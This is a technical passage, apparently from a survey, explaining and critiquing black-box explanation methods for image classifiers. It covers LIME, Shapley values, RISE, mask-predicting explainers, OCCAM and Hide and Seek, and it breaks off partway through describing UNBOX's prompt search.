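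The main test of LIME's faithfulness used text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on product reviews so that each decision depended on at most ten words, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. This is good evidence for the fitting procedure, but it doesn't test superpixels or grey patches. Bodria and colleagues found that on very small pictures LIME's default segmentation could treat the whole image as a single patch. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that hiding patches can't explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone doesn't belong to any one patch.

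### Shapley values and a worked example

In the same text experiments, a procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse than LIME on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. Shapley values handle such cases by considering every combination of parts. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For an image, the players are its regions and the winnings are the class score.

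Suppose a bird photograph has three regions, and the score for the correct species depends on which of them are visible:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Head | 0.5 |
| Body | 0.2 |
| Background | 0 |
| Head and body | 0.9 |
| Head and background | 0.5 |
| Body and background | 0.3 |
| All three | 1.0 |

We can start from a fully hidden picture, reveal the regions in six orders, and credit each region with the rise in score when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all six orders.

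| Order of appearance | Head | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, background | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Head, background, body | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Body, head, background | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Body, background, head | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Background, head, body | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Background, body, head | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.60** | **0.35** | **0.05** |

The three values add up to 1.0, the difference between the scores of the full and the empty picture. Removing one region at a time from the full picture lowers the score by 0.7 for the head, 0.5 for the body and 0.1 for the background, a total of 1.3.

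The extra 0.3 comes from interactions. The head alone scores 0.5 and the body alone 0.2, but together they score 0.9, a bonus of 0.2. The body and background together have a bonus of 0.1. Hiding either region in a pair removes the pair's whole bonus, so the separate drops count each bonus twice. Shapley values split each bonus equally between the two regions, which gives the head $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$.

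For $d$ regions, with $v(S)$ the score when only the set $S$ is visible, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

An exact calculation needs the score of every combination, which means $2^d$ queries. Three regions need 8 and twenty need about a million. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP family of methods, offers a cheaper route called KernelSHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) shows that a linear fit like LIME's produces Shapley values if the samples have the right weights. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out, a sample with $|z|$ visible regions must have the weight

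$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

and the fit must match the scores of the empty and full pictures exactly. KernelSHAP then estimates the values from a sample of the combinations.

In the bird example, the six partly hidden pictures each get a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 for the three regions. These values depend on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is so small that only the full picture and those with one hidden region count, they approach 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the same as the one-at-a-time drops. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) notes that LIME lacks the mathematical properties that single out Shapley values, so its explanations may be inconsistent. One of these properties is that two regions with the same effect in every combination get the same value. If either of two eyes is enough for a score of 1, each eye gets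 a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas occlusion gives both zero.

### RISE and the cost in queries

RISE doesn't need superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the picture by random masks and average the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked picture:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $M_i(\lambda)$ is the mask's value at pixel $\lambda$, between 0 (black) and 1 (unchanged), and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is its average. The result estimates the average score when the pixel is visible. To make a mask, RISE switches each cell of a 7-by-7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to cover the picture and shifts it by a random amount. Switching pixels independently would create too many possible masks to sample well, and the resulting speckle could itself change the classifier's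 answer.

RISE's formula gives 0.725 for the head, 0.60 for the body and 0.45 for the background when every combination of the bird's three regions is equally likely. The background adds almost nothing to the prediction, but it scores 0.45 because other regions are often visible with it. A region with no effect would score 0.425, the average over all eight combinations. Therefore, only the differences between regions in a RISE map are informative.

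Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with other methods on VGG-16 and ImageNet. They used deletion and insertion scores, which measure how the class probability changes as important pixels are removed or added.

| Method | Queries per picture | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square | 441 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
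| RISE | 4,000 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| Grad-CAM | Uses feature maps and gradients | 0.109 | 0.615 |

These results showed that methods with access only to a network's outputs could match one that uses its internals. They don't show that RISE uses queries more efficiently than LIME, since it had four times as many. Bodria and colleagues later compared the two on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet pictures. RISE scored clearly higher on insertion (0.50 to 0.34), but the difference in deletion scores (0.044 and 0.051) was small compared with the variation between pictures. The methods also highlighted different parts of individual pictures. In a photograph of an ice hockey game labelled "puck", LIME highlighted the ice and RISE highlighted a player.

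Explaining all 5,794 test pictures in CUB at 4,000 queries each would take about 23 million queries. That is a serious obstacle if a service charges for each query or limits their number. However, every query returns the scores for all classes, so the same 4,000 masked pictures can produce a map for each of the 200 species, or for any class margin, without further queries.

### A network trained to predict the mask

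The explainer built by Stalder and colleagues, a second network that predicts a mask for each class, avoids repeated queries. During training, it merges the masks of the classes present in the picture into a single mask $m$, and the classifier then receives two versions of the picture, one showing only what $m$ keeps and the other only what $m$ removes. The loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, has four terms:

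$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_e \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{area}} + \lambda_{tv} \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first term rewards correct classification of the kept part. The second rewards near-equal class probabilities for the removed part, so that no useful evidence remains there. The other two keep the masks small and smooth.

The method needs gradients because training has to calculate how a small change in a mask would alter the loss, which requires backpropagating through the classifier. It works with any architecture that allows backpropagation and keeps the classifier's weights fixed, but it needs more access than the classifier's outputs alone.

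The trained explainer took 8 seconds to explain VGG-16's classifications of 210 pictures, while RISE took about 75 minutes on the same hardware. Training took up to 12 hours, so the explainer saves time overall after roughly 2,000 pictures.

The explainer's masks also separated classes better than RISE's. For photographs containing a cat, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 0.61 when it was given only what the explainer's cat mask kept, and 0.06 when it was given only what the dog mask kept. With RISE's masks, the averages were 0.50 and 0.42. The explainer had an advantage in this test, because its training rewarded masks that keep a class recognisable to VGG-16.

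The trained explainer is faster but less faithful to the classifier. It doesn't run the classifier on a new picture, so its mask predicts what would matter instead of measuring it. Because it learns from the true labels, it can also pick up things that the classifier missed. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that in rare cases it may have learned to detect an object better than the classifier. Someone with access to the scores can check a mask by submitting the masked picture to the classifier.

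### The filler problem

As with the zebra's stripes, a grey patch over a bird's head both hides part of the picture and adds something new to it, whereas Mill's method requires that only one thing changes. The classifier wasn't trained on pictures of birds with grey patches over their heads, so a fall in the score for lazuli bunting may be a response to the patch rather than to the missing head.

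Two observations suggest the concern is justified. Stalder and colleagues report that an entirely black image gets relatively high scores for all classes. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may be classified as a balloon, so the outline of a mask can itself affect the scores. Measuring the class margin doesn't solve this problem. If unfamiliar images produce more even scores across classes, the margin shrinks regardless of what the patch covers.

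Researchers have tried many fillers for masked regions. The occlusion square is a uniform grey, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixel values. This removes the uniform surface but adds noise that is just as rare in photographs. RISE fades regions to black, with soft edges to avoid sharp outlines. But a black patch on a black bird hides the texture and leaves the colour unchanged.

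Blurring a region produces a more natural picture, but it removes less information. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings and the coarse information that remains. They therefore used blur when adding regions and a constant colour when deleting them. Blur also preserves colour, so a blurred lazuli bunting still has a blue head. If blue is the concept that matters, the score may barely change, and the explanation will wrongly show the head as unimportant.

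A more principled answer is to replace the hidden region with realistic content. Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average over everything that could plausibly have been there, given the visible part $x_S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

A generative model paints several versions of the hidden region (inpainting), and the explainer averages the classifier's scores for them. With ten versions per mask, RISE's 4,000 queries become 40,000. The generative model can also undo the removal. If someone hides part of a zebra's flank, a good model will paint the stripes back in, and the score will hardly change. If someone hides a bird's head, the model might paint the head of another species, and the drop in score would reflect both the loss of the original head and the effect of the new one.

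The stripes example shows how easy it is to confuse two questions, whether the classifier responds to the pixels in a region and whether the region contains information that the rest of the picture lacks. Realistic inpainting answers the second question. To answer the first, the tester has to break the usual connection between the region and its surroundings, which means accepting some unnatural pictures. KernelSHAP breaks this connection by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that KernelSHAP fills hidden parts from a fixed reference and so treats features as independent, which the head and body of a bird clearly aren't.

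Another option is to train the classifier on pictures with missing regions, which should make masked pictures less unlike its training data. Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues survey train a separate model for each subset of features. However, an outsider can't retrain the classifier, and retraining would produce a different model from the one that needed explaining.

Placing a patch of the same size and colour elsewhere in the picture shows how much of a drop in the score comes from the patch itself, as the black patch did in the husky and malamute experiment. This control is imperfect because a patch on a face may be stranger than one on grass. Repeating the test with several fillers also helps, because a drop that appears with grey, blur and inpainting is much harder to attribute to any one of them. However, blurring a region that matters only for its colour would not lower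 the score.

### From regions to concepts

To turn high-scoring regions into a concept, an explainer still has to establish that regions in different pictures show the same thing, and then name it.

The first step is easy with text because a word such as "Posting" is the same feature wherever it appears. Ribeiro and colleagues summarise a text classifier by adding up the weights that LIME gives each word across many documents. With images, patch 17 in one photograph doesn't correspond to patch 17 in another. They suggested comparing superpixels by their colours or other features, but left the problem to future work. Zeiler and Fergus had grouped regions by hand, covering the same eye or the nose in five photographs of dogs. Covering the same part changed the features in an intermediate layer more consistently across dogs than covering random parts did. This suggests that the network represents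 corresponding parts in similar ways, but measuring the changes requires access to its feature maps.

People can misname what a classifier is responding to even when the explanation highlights the right region. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. LIME had highlighted patches of background, and the students supplied the word "snow". But Ribeiro and colleagues report that the classifier also predicted "wolf" when the bottom of the picture was merely light. To find out whether it was responding to snow or to brightness, someone would have to test it on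 pictures with pale sand or concrete.

With CAVLI, Shukla tries to connect LIME's regions to concepts named in advance. The method starts with example pictures of a concept such as stripes, and uses TCAV to find a direction in one of the network's layers that separates their activations from those of other pictures. The gradient along this direction measures how sensitive the class score is to the concept. CAVLI then divides the picture to be explained into superpixels, creates randomly masked versions and fits two linear functions to them. One predicts the class score from the visible superpixels, as in LIME, and the other predicts the concept sensitivity. If the same superpixels have high weights in both, Shukla takes the decision to depend on the concept. The dependency score is the correlation between the two sets of weights, multiplied by the concept sensitivity for the whole picture.

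Shukla tested CAVLI on 100 pictures per class with three networks, none of them a VGG. The average results for "zebra" were:

| Network | Stripes: CAVLI | Grassland: CAVLI | Stripes: TCAV | Grassland: TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| InceptionNet | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Shukla writes that stripes scored highest for GoogleNet and ResNet-50 and that grassland was more strongly associated with zebra for InceptionNet. But in the published CAVLI scores, stripes rank above grassland only for InceptionNet. This weakens the claim that CAVLI follows TCAV, which ranks stripes above grassland for all three networks.

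If the correlation and the sensitivity are both negative, their product is positive and can be mistaken for dependence. Overlap is also weaker evidence than a direct test, because a striped patch may get its high weight from the outline of the belly rather than the stripes. Both linear functions come from the same masked pictures, so a reaction to the filler could affect both and create a correlation between them.

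CAVLI needs full access to the classifier because its concept half relies on TCAV. Doing something similar without that access would require another way to find the stripes, such as a separate vision model that can locate them from a written description.

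## Removing a named concept and measuring the change in score

OCCAM (2026) and *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) use such a vision model to test named concepts instead of anonymous patches. In both, a person or a language model proposes a concept such as "beak", the vision model finds it in the picture, and an editing step removes it. The classifier then scores the original and the edited picture. The difference between the scores is the concept's effect in that picture, and the average difference over many pictures is its overall effect.

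Both methods need only the classifier's output scores. The other models they use are part of the explainer, and errors in those models end up in the explanation.

### How OCCAM works

OCCAM gives each picture to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, which lists the concepts it finds. There is no fixed vocabulary. SAM 3, a segmentation model, takes each name and returns a mask of the pixels that belong to it. OCCAM discards any concept for which SAM 3 produces no valid mask. LaMa, an inpainting model, then fills the masked area to match its surroundings. If $\hat{y}$ is the class predicted for the original picture $x$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the picture without concept $i$, the concept's score is

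$$s_i = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

Each concept is removed separately, so a picture with ten concepts needs eleven queries.

OCCAM stores the results in a graph with entries for classes, images and concepts. Each pair of image and concept also has its own entry, which contains the change in score, the mask and the edited image. A user can query the graph for the average drop in score per concept across all images classified as "macaw", and a language model writes a report from the results. The graph makes the measurements easier to search, but it doesn't correct bad masks.

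### OCCAM's tests

Russo and colleagues first tested whether removing OCCAM's concepts lowers the score of the predicted class. They used Broden, a collection of 63,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, and compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which uses a network's activations. They used the same procedure to remove the regions each method found, on 15,380 images per network. The table gives the average percentage drop in confidence across an image's concepts, the largest drop, and the largest change in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

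| Network | Average drop, CE-FAM (%) | Average drop, OCCAM (%) | Largest drop, CE-FAM (%) | Largest drop, OCCAM (%) | Log-odds change, CE-FAM | Log-odds change, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.2 | 47.2 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 87.8 | 95.9 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 46.2 | 49.7 | 87.0 | 96.2 | 5.1 | 6.8 |

OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6 per cent of images, compared with 82.0 per cent for CE-FAM. But the drops in confidence are hard to interpret. Any rise in confidence counts as zero, so even a classifier that reacted to edits at random would show a positive average drop. The largest drop also tends to grow with the number of concepts tried and the size of their masks. The comparison excludes only masks that cover at least 99 per cent of the picture, so a method can do better just by removing more of the picture.

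Russo and colleagues argue that inpainting artefacts don't explain the drops in score, because the edited images are statistically close to the originals. They measured a Fréchet inception distance of 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S. This distance compares whole collections of images, so it can be small even if some edits are poor. It also doesn't measure whether an edit removed only the named concept.

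The second test compared OCCAM's regions with the object outlines of 12,419 ImageNet-S images. For each image, Russo and colleagues chose the proposed concept whose name was closest to the true label. They multiplied its mask by a Grad-CAM map, so the test needed full access to the classifier, although OCCAM doesn't. On ResNet-50, the share of regions that matched the outline well was 0.68 for OCCAM and 0.74 for CE-FAM. The shares were 0.68 and 0.53 on ResNet-18, and 0.66 and 0.78 on the vision transformer. OCCAM scored higher only on ResNet-18, which doesn't support their claim that it matches or surpasses earlier methods across architectures.

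OCCAM's results for the two residual networks were identical to two decimal places on all three measures in this test. We'd expect this if the results depend mostly on SAM 3, which never uses the classifier. The test shows that OCCAM can find the labelled object, but it is little evidence of what the classifier uses.

Russo and colleagues also tested CLIP and SigLIP, which place pictures and captions in a shared vector space and classify a picture by its closest caption. Removing the one, two and three most influential concepts for each classifier reduced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.23, 0.11 and 0.07 for one version of CLIP, and from 0.78 to 0.29, 0.17 and 0.14 for SigLIP. They suggest that SigLIP's evidence is more spread out. But they report no results for removing random regions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to the chosen concepts.

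Thirty people and four language models rated OCCAM's written reports for five classes. On average, the people gave reports based on the graph 4.70 out of 5 and reports based on plain summaries of the same measurements 4.55. The raters compared the reports with pictures, so a plausible report could score well even if it described the classifier wrongly.

### The macaw and the size of the mask

According to OCCAM's report on the macaw class, the classifier relies most on "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", which all have very large average drops in score when the concept is removed. The drops for "beak" and "eye" are very small, so the report concludes that the classifier doesn't mainly use the shape of the beak or eye.

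That inference doesn't follow. A mask for "parrot" has to cover the whole bird, so once LaMa has filled the gap with background, there is no macaw left to recognise. Four of the five leading concepts name the whole animal, so they probably have nearly the same mask and amount to one measurement. They show only that the classifier's score depends on the bird being visible.

In the earlier example of a bird photograph with three regions, hiding the head lowers the score by 0.7, hiding the body lowers it by 0.5, and hiding both lowers it by 1.0. If hiding more of a picture never raises the score, hiding an area lowers the score at least as much as hiding any part of it. "Parrot" would therefore rank at least as high as "beak" even if the beak provided most of the evidence.

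For the CLIP and SigLIP experiment, Russo and colleagues adjusted each concept's importance for its size. Dividing the drop in probability by the mask's share of the picture, the obvious adjustment, can favour small concepts too much. If the classifier gives "macaw" a probability of 0.9, a concept whose mask covers 45 per cent of the picture can score at most $0.9/0.45 = 2$. A beak covering 1 per cent gets the same score if removing it lowers the probability by just 0.02.

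A fairer test would remove the beak from one copy of the photograph and an equally large patch of plumage from another. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) uses a related control, cutting an object-shaped mask into four pieces and moving them to opposite corners. The masked area stays the same, but its outline no longer reveals the object the way a sunglasses-shaped hole would. This control works less well for a macaw that fills the picture, because the moved pieces still cover parts of the bird.

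Another check is to enlarge the mask gradually. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) did this for CUB, using networks that predict attributes such as a white tail, and increased the masked distance around the tail's centre thirtyfold. Larger masks changed more predictions, but even large ones had little effect on confident predictions. The paper attributes this to the networks inferring the tail's colour from correlated features such as the colour of the chest. If a species classifier also relies on correlated features, removing the beak may lower its score only slightly, even if the classifier uses the beak when it's visible.

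### How Hide and Seek works

Hide and Seek starts with a concept chosen by the user and searches an image database for pictures that show it. SigLIP converts the concept's name into a vector. Tokas and colleagues then subtract the average text vector, because SigLIP places text and images in different regions of its space. They also make the concept vectors orthogonal so that related concepts, such as "bald" and "male", overlap less. Each concept's vector therefore depends on which other concepts are included. The method keeps the 50 pictures closest to the final vector $v_c^*$.

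To locate the concept, SigLIP divides each picture into square patches and compares each patch with $v_c^*$. Hide and Seek hides the patches whose similarity is above

$$\tau_c = \mu_c + 1.5\,\sigma_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities. About 7 per cent of patches exceed the threshold, close to the share of a normal distribution that lies more than 1.5 standard deviations above its mean. The typical mask is therefore about the same size for every concept. This gives large objects less of an advantage than they have in OCCAM, but a zebra that fills half the picture stays mostly visible. A concept that appears nowhere in the database also gets a mask.

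The method has seven ways to fill the hidden patches: blur, black, white, an average colour, noise, blurred noise, and a hue shift that replaces each colour with its complement. For each picture, it chooses the fill that moves SigLIP's image vector most directly away from the concept:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{f}\ \cos\big(\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x}_f),\ v_c^*\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is SigLIP's image vector and $\tilde{x}_f$ is the picture with fill $f$. The hue shift could remove the blue from a lazuli bunting's head without changing its texture or brightness, but the head would turn orange, which might count as evidence for another species. The chosen fill is also the one that best hides the concept from SigLIP, and the classifier may respond to it differently.

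The local attribution is the drop in the class probability for one picture. The global attribution is the average drop divided by the standard deviation $s_c$ of the individual drops:

$$A_c = \frac{1}{s_c}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[p_y(x_i)-p_y(\tilde{x}_i)\big], \qquad K = 50$$

Tokas and colleagues divide each concept's average drop in probability by its standard deviation to lower the scores of concepts with noisy measurements. As a result, a concept with a small, consistent effect can rank above one with a large, variable effect. If hiding a concept lowers the probability by 0.6 in half the pictures and has no effect in the others, its average drop is 0.3 and its standard deviation is about 0.3, so it scores about 1. Another concept with an average drop of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.005 scores 4.

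Hide and Seek makes at most 2,600 queries for 26 concepts, with 50 pictures per concept and two versions of each picture. This is fewer than RISE uses for a single picture.

The method selects the pictures that best show the concept, whatever class they belong to. This matters little for a classifier that separates men from women. But when testing how "stripes" affects the score for "zebra", a general database might return shirts and flags. The classifier would give these a near-zero probability of "zebra" with or without the stripes, so the method would measure almost no effect. Someone explaining why a classifier chose zebra over horse needs a database of zebras and similar animals.

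### Testing masks against masks

Tokas and colleagues tested Hide and Seek on celebrity faces from CelebA and everyday scenes from COCO-Stuff. For CelebA, they used two classes, "attractive" and "male", and 26 facial attributes as concepts. For COCO-Stuff, they used 20 classes and 103 concepts. To get reference scores, they painted each concept black in 100 pictures and averaged the drop in the class probability. The masks used to locate the concepts came from existing annotations for CelebA and from detection and segmentation models for COCO-Stuff.

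The table compares Hide and Seek with TCAV and with concept-bottleneck surrogates, which are trained to copy the classifier's answers using named concepts. It gives each method's Spearman rank correlation with the reference scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Dataset and network | TCAV | Best of three surrogates | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.319 | 0.208 | 0.615 |
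| CelebA, vision transformer | 0.213 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt | 0.192 | 0.291 | 0.421 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.030 | 0.168 | 0.315 |
| COCO-Stuff, vision transformer | 0.085 | 0.211 | 0.342 |
| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | 0.117 | 0.214 | 0.257 |

Hide and Seek has an advantage because it measures almost the same thing as the reference, the drop in probability when a region is hidden. TCAV measures sensitivity inside the network, and the surrogate scores are the weights of a different model. Despite this advantage, Hide and Seek's correlations with the reference on COCO-Stuff are only 0.26 to 0.34, which suggests that the choice of pictures, masks and fills, together with the division by spread, greatly changes the ranking.

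The COCO-Stuff results also don't cover beaks. Tokas and colleagues excluded "beak" and 26 other concepts because many of the example pictures were mislabelled.

They acknowledge that the similarity to the reference might inflate their results, and respond in Appendix G with an experiment that doesn't use masked reference scores. They added a coloured block to some of the training pictures, with a different colour for each class, and trained classifiers with the block in 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the pictures. The more often the block appeared, the more a classifier could rely on it instead of real concepts, so a good explanation method should give those concepts less weight.

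Hide and Seek's average attribution fell as expected. Its correlation with the classifiers' reliance on real concepts was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, compared with 0.27 and −0.42 for TCAV. None of the three surrogates had a positive correlation on both datasets. The appendix text describes a correlation with accuracy on clean pictures at four rates, but the table's caption refers to an accuracy gap at eleven rates. The reported significance levels fit eleven rates.

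The experiment shows that Hide and Seek's scores depend on what the classifier learned. It doesn't show that the method identifies the right concepts, because it averages effect sizes over all concepts. If a classifier relies on the coloured block, hiding anything else will have little effect, so hiding random patches might pass the test too. A stricter test would add the block to the list of concepts and check whether the method ranks it first.

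*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removed concepts from pictures and compared the drop in class probability with the change in importance according to Visual-TCAV, which is calculated from the network's internals. The two had a rank correlation of 0.656, which suggests that the drop reflects something about how the network represents the concept. But both measurements used the same edited pictures, so an edit that removed too much could affect both.

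### Errors from the proposing and segmenting models

OCCAM can't test a concept that Gemma 3 doesn't propose. For a husky in snow, a language model may well suggest "snow", but it's less likely to suggest "a light area at the bottom of the picture", which may be what the classifier uses. Hide and Seek has the user supply the list of concepts, so it depends on the user's guesses. Tokas and colleagues point out that their method can't handle concepts such as lighting, which have no location to mask.

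SAM 3 can return a good mask for the wrong concept. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested segmentation models on 2,146 edited pictures, each paired with a correct name and a misleading one. When they placed a teddy bear in a snowy scene and asked for "polar bear", SAM 3 segmented the teddy bear with high confidence. If Gemma 3 also mistook the teddy bear for a polar bear, OCCAM would record the drop in score under "polar bear". On bird photographs, a request for "hooked beak" might return a straight beak, and OCCAM would then attribute the drop to a shape that isn't there. Liang and colleagues designed their pictures to mislead, so such errors may be rarer in ordinary photographs.

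SAM 3 also misses concepts that are present, depending on how the request is worded. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that SAM 3 accepted "glass" for 93 per cent of pictures in a test set of transparent objects, but "see-through object" for only 1 per cent. In a collection of camouflaged animals, it accepted the animal's name for 67 per cent of pictures and "camouflaged animal" for 6 per cent. SAM 3 had often located the right area internally, but a separate score for whether the concept was present blocked the result.

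OCCAM discards concepts without a mask, so these failures affect which concepts it can report. Plain names such as "parrot" are more likely to be kept than descriptive phrases, and they also tend to have the largest masks. Specialist terms such as "supercilium", the stripe above a bird's eye, may also be a problem, since *SAM 3* (2025) reports that the model struggles with terms outside its usual domain.

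### Whether one removal supports a causal claim

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier's output as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

The $do$ notation means that someone adds or removes the concept, instead of comparing pictures that happen to have it with pictures that don't.

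A concept's causal effect can differ from its TCAV score, as it did for a network trained to separate horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90 per cent of horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of vertical bars were green, but the network learned to ignore colour. Changing a bar's colour had no effect on the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, probably because colour and class were so strongly correlated.

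OCCAM and Hide and Seek also change the picture and keep the classifier fixed, so the edit causes any change in the score. To attribute that change to the concept, we have to assume that the edit changed only that concept. Goyal and colleagues state this assumption and warn that it can fail. It fails for "parrot", because any edit that removes a parrot also removes its beak.

Both methods also remove a concept only from pictures selected because they seem to show it. They can estimate how much a macaw's hooked beak contributes to the score in those pictures, but not how adding a hooked beak to a finch would change the score.

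Like occlusion, removing one concept at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead search for two kinds of minimal concept sets: those that change the prediction when erased, and those that preserve it when everything else is erased. They tested the method on networks including VGG-19, and it requires editing the network's internal activations.

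Someone with access only to the model's outputs could remove combinations of regions instead. Ten concepts have 45 pairs and 120 triples, which is few enough to test for one photograph. But many different sets of regions may change the prediction when removed. For pictures that VGG-19 correctly classified as cats, one of the algorithms used by Canizales and colleagues found an average of 337 such sets per picture.

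### From a drop in score to a change in margin

OCCAM and Hide and Seek both measure how much a concept supports one class, without naming a rival. To make either score discriminative, we can replace the drop in the class score with the change in the class margin. This is a derivation from the definitions above, and neither paper does it. For classes $a$ and $b$ and $n$ pictures containing concept $k$, the average effect is

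$$D_{a,b}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln\frac{p_a(x_i)}{p_b(x_i)} - \ln\frac{p_a(\tilde{x}_i)}{p_b(\tilde{x}_i)}\right].$$

It needs no further queries. For Hide and Seek, we can still divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The rival should be the same in every picture, because an average over different rivals would combine answers to different questions.

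The three invented edits to the zebra photograph show what changes:

| Hidden part | Drop in zebra probability | Drop in zebra log-odds | Drop in zebra–horse margin | Drop in zebra–cow margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mane | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0 | 2 |
| Stripes | 0.70 | 3.48 | 3.5 | 3 |

The log-odds that Russo and colleagues used in their evaluation compare one class with all the others combined:

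$$\ln\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = -\ln\sum_{j\neq a}e^{-(z_a-z_j)}$$

The closest rival class dominates the sum, so the log-odds are often close to the margin over that rival. But removing a concept can lower the log-odds even if the concept doesn't separate the class from its rival, as in the mane example.

With only two classes, the log-odds and the margin are the same, so Hide and Seek's results for a classifier that chooses between "male" and "not male" are discriminative. For its experiment on image captions, Tokas and colleagues subtracted the total probability of female words from that of male words. In nine of ten captioning models, "tie" was among the 20 concepts that most favoured male words. This score is close to discriminative because it compares two alternatives, but it uses the difference of their probabilities instead of the logarithm of their ratio.

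The margin also reduces the advantage of large masks when parts of an object favour different classes. Suppose that hiding a macaw's beak lowers the margin of "macaw" over "lorikeet", another parrot, by 3, and hiding the plumage raises it by 2. If the effects add, hiding the whole bird lowers the margin by only 1, so "beak" ranks above "parrot". Evidence that the picture shows some kind of parrot raises both logits and cancels out. When all the parts favour the same class, the largest mask still lowers the margin most, so the comparison needs controls of equal area.

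Removing the whole bird can also leave both species with probabilities close to zero, and if the service rounds either one to zero, the margin can't be calculated.

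## Generating images to find what a class responds to

OCCAM and Hide and Seek need photographs that already show the concept they test. Other methods generate images, keep the ones that raise the score for a class, and identify concepts from those images or the words used to generate them.

This approach is called activation maximisation. *Diffexplainer* (2024) applies it to text-to-image models, which turn a description $t$ into a picture $G(t)$. If $f_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, the aim is to find

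$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t}\ f_c\big(G(t)\big).$$

Diffexplainer and its successor DEXTER (2025) look for the best description by adjusting a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that stands in for words. According to Carnemolla and colleagues, both need access to the classifier's internals. Their method, UNBOX, has language models edit a text prompt instead, so it needs only the class probability.

### How UNBOX searches

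UNBOX is meant to work even if a service doesn't disclose what its classes are. The language models don't know the name of the target class, only that they should raise its score. Each step of the search works as follows:

1. A text-to-image model, FLUX.1-schnell, draws a picture from the current prompt. The first prompt is "a picture of a random object".
2. The classifier scores the picture, and UNBOX reads the probability of the target class, $s_t$.
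3. UNBOX calculates a trend, $T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}$, where $\bar{s}_{t-1} = \alpha s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\bar{s}_{t-2}$ is a moving average of earlier scores. The trend counts as up or down if it exceeds 0.0001 in either direction, and otherwise as flat.
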